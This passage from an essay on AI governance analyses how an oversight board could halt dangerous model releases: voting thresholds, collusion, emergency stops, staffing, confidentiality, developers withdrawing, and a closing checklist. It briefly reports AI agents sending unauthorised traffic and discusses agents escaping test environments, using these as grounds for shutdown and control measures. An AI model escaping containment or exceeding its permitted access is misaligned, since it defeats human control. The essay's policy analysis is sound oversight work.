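If two members of a full board collude, and good and bad proposals are equally common, requiring a fifth vote blocks two more good releases for every bad one it stops. The fifth vote is worth requiring if a bad release does more than twice as much harm as blocking a good one. That seems likely for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, so alternates are the better fix here. Four votes would suit a board that reviewed less dangerous products. Its members would have to vote at the same time, because with a threshold of four, two colluders could sign two contradictory orders.

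### One interest controls three seats

Seven appointers can still choose three people who share an interest, for instance if all three used to work for the same developer and hope to return. To clear a dangerous model from that developer, those three would need two of the other four to vote for it by mistake, which happens 18% of the time at the same error rate. They can't prevent a stop, because the other four have enough votes to impose one.

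However, they can do a lot of damage to other developers. They can block a competitor's releases and impose 14-day stops on it, and the other four members don't have the votes to remove them, so the competitor has to rely on a court. It would help to have members step aside from cases involving a former employer or its direct competitors, if alternates fill their places. Without alternates, the board would have too few members to clear anything.

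### Two parties try to amend the charter

Suppose that changing the board's charter takes five members' votes and the consent of any appointer who would lose a seat, and that changes take effect after a year. Then neither two members nor two of the private appointers can change the charter on their own.

But the governor and the legislature's majority can get around all of them by repealing the law that created the board. They may belong to the same party, and the opposition's appointee can't stop them. In California, voters could pass the law themselves through a ballot initiative. The legislature then couldn't change it without another public vote, unless the initiative allowed it to. Mistakes in an initiative would be hard to correct, so it should let the board set technical details, such as the size at which a training run counts as large.

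Congress could still override a state law. Developers could promise in contracts to keep the same arrangement if that happened, but someone besides the developer and the state would need the right to enforce those contracts.

### When a decision has to come within hours

An AI agent can do a lot of harm while a board's seven members arrange a meeting. Faster voting wouldn't remove every delay, though. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

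The board also has to hear about incidents in time. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, one day longer than the board's stop would last. The state's new recommendations would cut the deadline to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

Once members know of a danger, three of them can sign a stop from wherever they are. If that is too slow, the member on duty could order a 48-hour stop that lapses unless two others join it. A rival could then halt a developer for two days by bribing just one person. The board could reduce this risk by choosing the duty member by lot each week and suspending the power of anyone whose emergency stop a court finds groundless.

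Some systems will act faster than any person can. Stock exchanges deal with a similar problem by halting trading automatically when prices fall to a level fixed in advance. A developer could likewise be required to shut down, without waiting for a vote, any agent that leaves its test environment. The developer would need a shutdown method that works. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations would require developers to write verified plans for shutting down their models.

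### Too few people who are both qualified and independent

Developers pay much more than governments, and Wills counts this among the reasons supervisors may become too friendly to the companies they oversee. *Who Can Say No?* concedes that people able to do the work have often worked for a developer or will do so later.

Only some of the seven members need to be able to interpret a model's test results, as long as the board has expert staff. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working on each of the eight largest American banking groups. At that rate, a board overseeing five developers would need 75 to 100 staff. Wills thinks governments can attract these experts by offering them public service and real authority.

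This reply creates a new opening for collusion. If only two members understand the evidence, the other five will tend to follow them. Two colluding experts could then get three more votes without bribing anyone, so the voting threshold would give little protection. The staff should therefore report to all seven members at once, and an outside team drawn by lot should repeat a sample of the tests. Expert staff also need some protection from the experts on the board, such as a rule that two members alone cannot dismiss them.

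California's recommendations would have the state license evaluators and perhaps assign their work. An evaluator who loses a licence should be able to appeal to a court.

### Secrets that could leak

Wills warns that hackers could target supervisors who have access to a developer's secrets. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a map of who holds each power also shows where to apply pressure, and that a record of a safety decision can reveal a weakness to anyone who wants to exploit it.

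The board can do most of its work without removing the developer's most valuable secrets from its offices. To learn whether an agent escaped from a test, for example, members need access to the logs and the engineers who ran the test, but not a copy of the model. Members and their staff could read sensitive files at the developer's offices, on computers that record who opened what. This record would make theft harder, but a developer that held it could see which files worried the board, so a court or another outsider should keep it.

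Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a developer withhold content from the public but never hide that a decision was made. The board could apply the same rule to dissents, so that colluders could never hide that a member had dissented.

### Developers that never agreed

A board based on a contract has no power over a company that refuses to sign, and may have little over one that signs. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract, reorganise itself or move the work abroad.

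Meta's experience gives some support to this objection. In January 2025 the company ended its fact-checking programmes and loosened its rules on what users may post. It did not consult the Oversight Board first, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The board could still issue binding decisions in its cases, but it had no say over this more important change. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that the board relies on Meta for its funding and that no other company has publicly shown interest in working with it.

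Banking provides a more encouraging example. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house that examined its members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. Expulsion mattered because banks needed the clearing house. An AI contract would need comparable pressure, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers and suppliers of computing power to deal only with supervised developers. They would also delay the stop power until a set number of developers had signed, so that the first to sign wouldn't have to slow down alone.

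The contract should at least require long notice before a developer can leave, and keep any current stop in force after it leaves. Only a law can bind developers that refuse to sign. A state law can't reach a company that moves to another country, and once a developer has published a model for anyone to copy, no board can recall the copies. These limits are good reasons to review the most dangerous models before release, but a stop is still useful for companies within the board's reach.

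### Stopping a rival

Misuse is the most serious objection to this design, because a stop takes only three votes. Two members paid by a rival need just one honest colleague to vote with them by mistake. If each of the other five independently misjudges one case in five, at least one of them will err in about two-thirds of cases.

Raising the threshold to four would reduce this chance to 26%, but it would also raise the chance of two colluders being able to prevent a necessary stop, from 6% to 26%. The better threshold depends on how the harm of a two-week delay compares with that of a dangerous model. The developer may lose money and perhaps its lead over a competitor during a delay, but the delay is temporary. Some of the harms the board is meant to prevent can't be undone, so three votes still seem the better choice.

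The developer also needs a quick way to challenge a stop. It should be able to see the reasons the same day and get a hearing within two or three days. California's recommendations include another useful limit, which would require officials to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and to withdraw it when the danger has passed. If a model is dangerous only when it has internet access, for example, the board should cut that access and let the rest of the work continue.

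### A checklist for any proposed board

These questions apply to a government agency, a company committee or a body created by contract.

1. What can it stop? A power over public releases doesn't cover training or the developer's own use of a model.
2. What happens if it does nothing? Look for a high threshold where inaction is safe and a low one where it isn't.
3. Can any two members, or any two parties, approve a decision or block one? Count the consent of outside officials too. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could prevent a stop by itself.
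4. Do the answers change when one seat is empty? If they do, check who can delay an appointment.
5. Do any members share an appointer, a political party, a source of income or a likely next employer? Treat each such group as one party and count again.
6. Who pays for it, and could it survive if its two largest contributors left?
7. How soon does it hear about an incident, and how soon can it act?
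8. What can one outvoted member do without anyone's permission? The member needs the full evidence and a court or other forum that neither colluder controls.
9. Who can change its charter, abolish it or withdraw from it? Two parties that can do so together can ignore every other safeguard.
10. How does a developer challenge a wrongful stop, and when does the stop end if nobody acts?
11. Has anyone used or tested its strongest power? Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.
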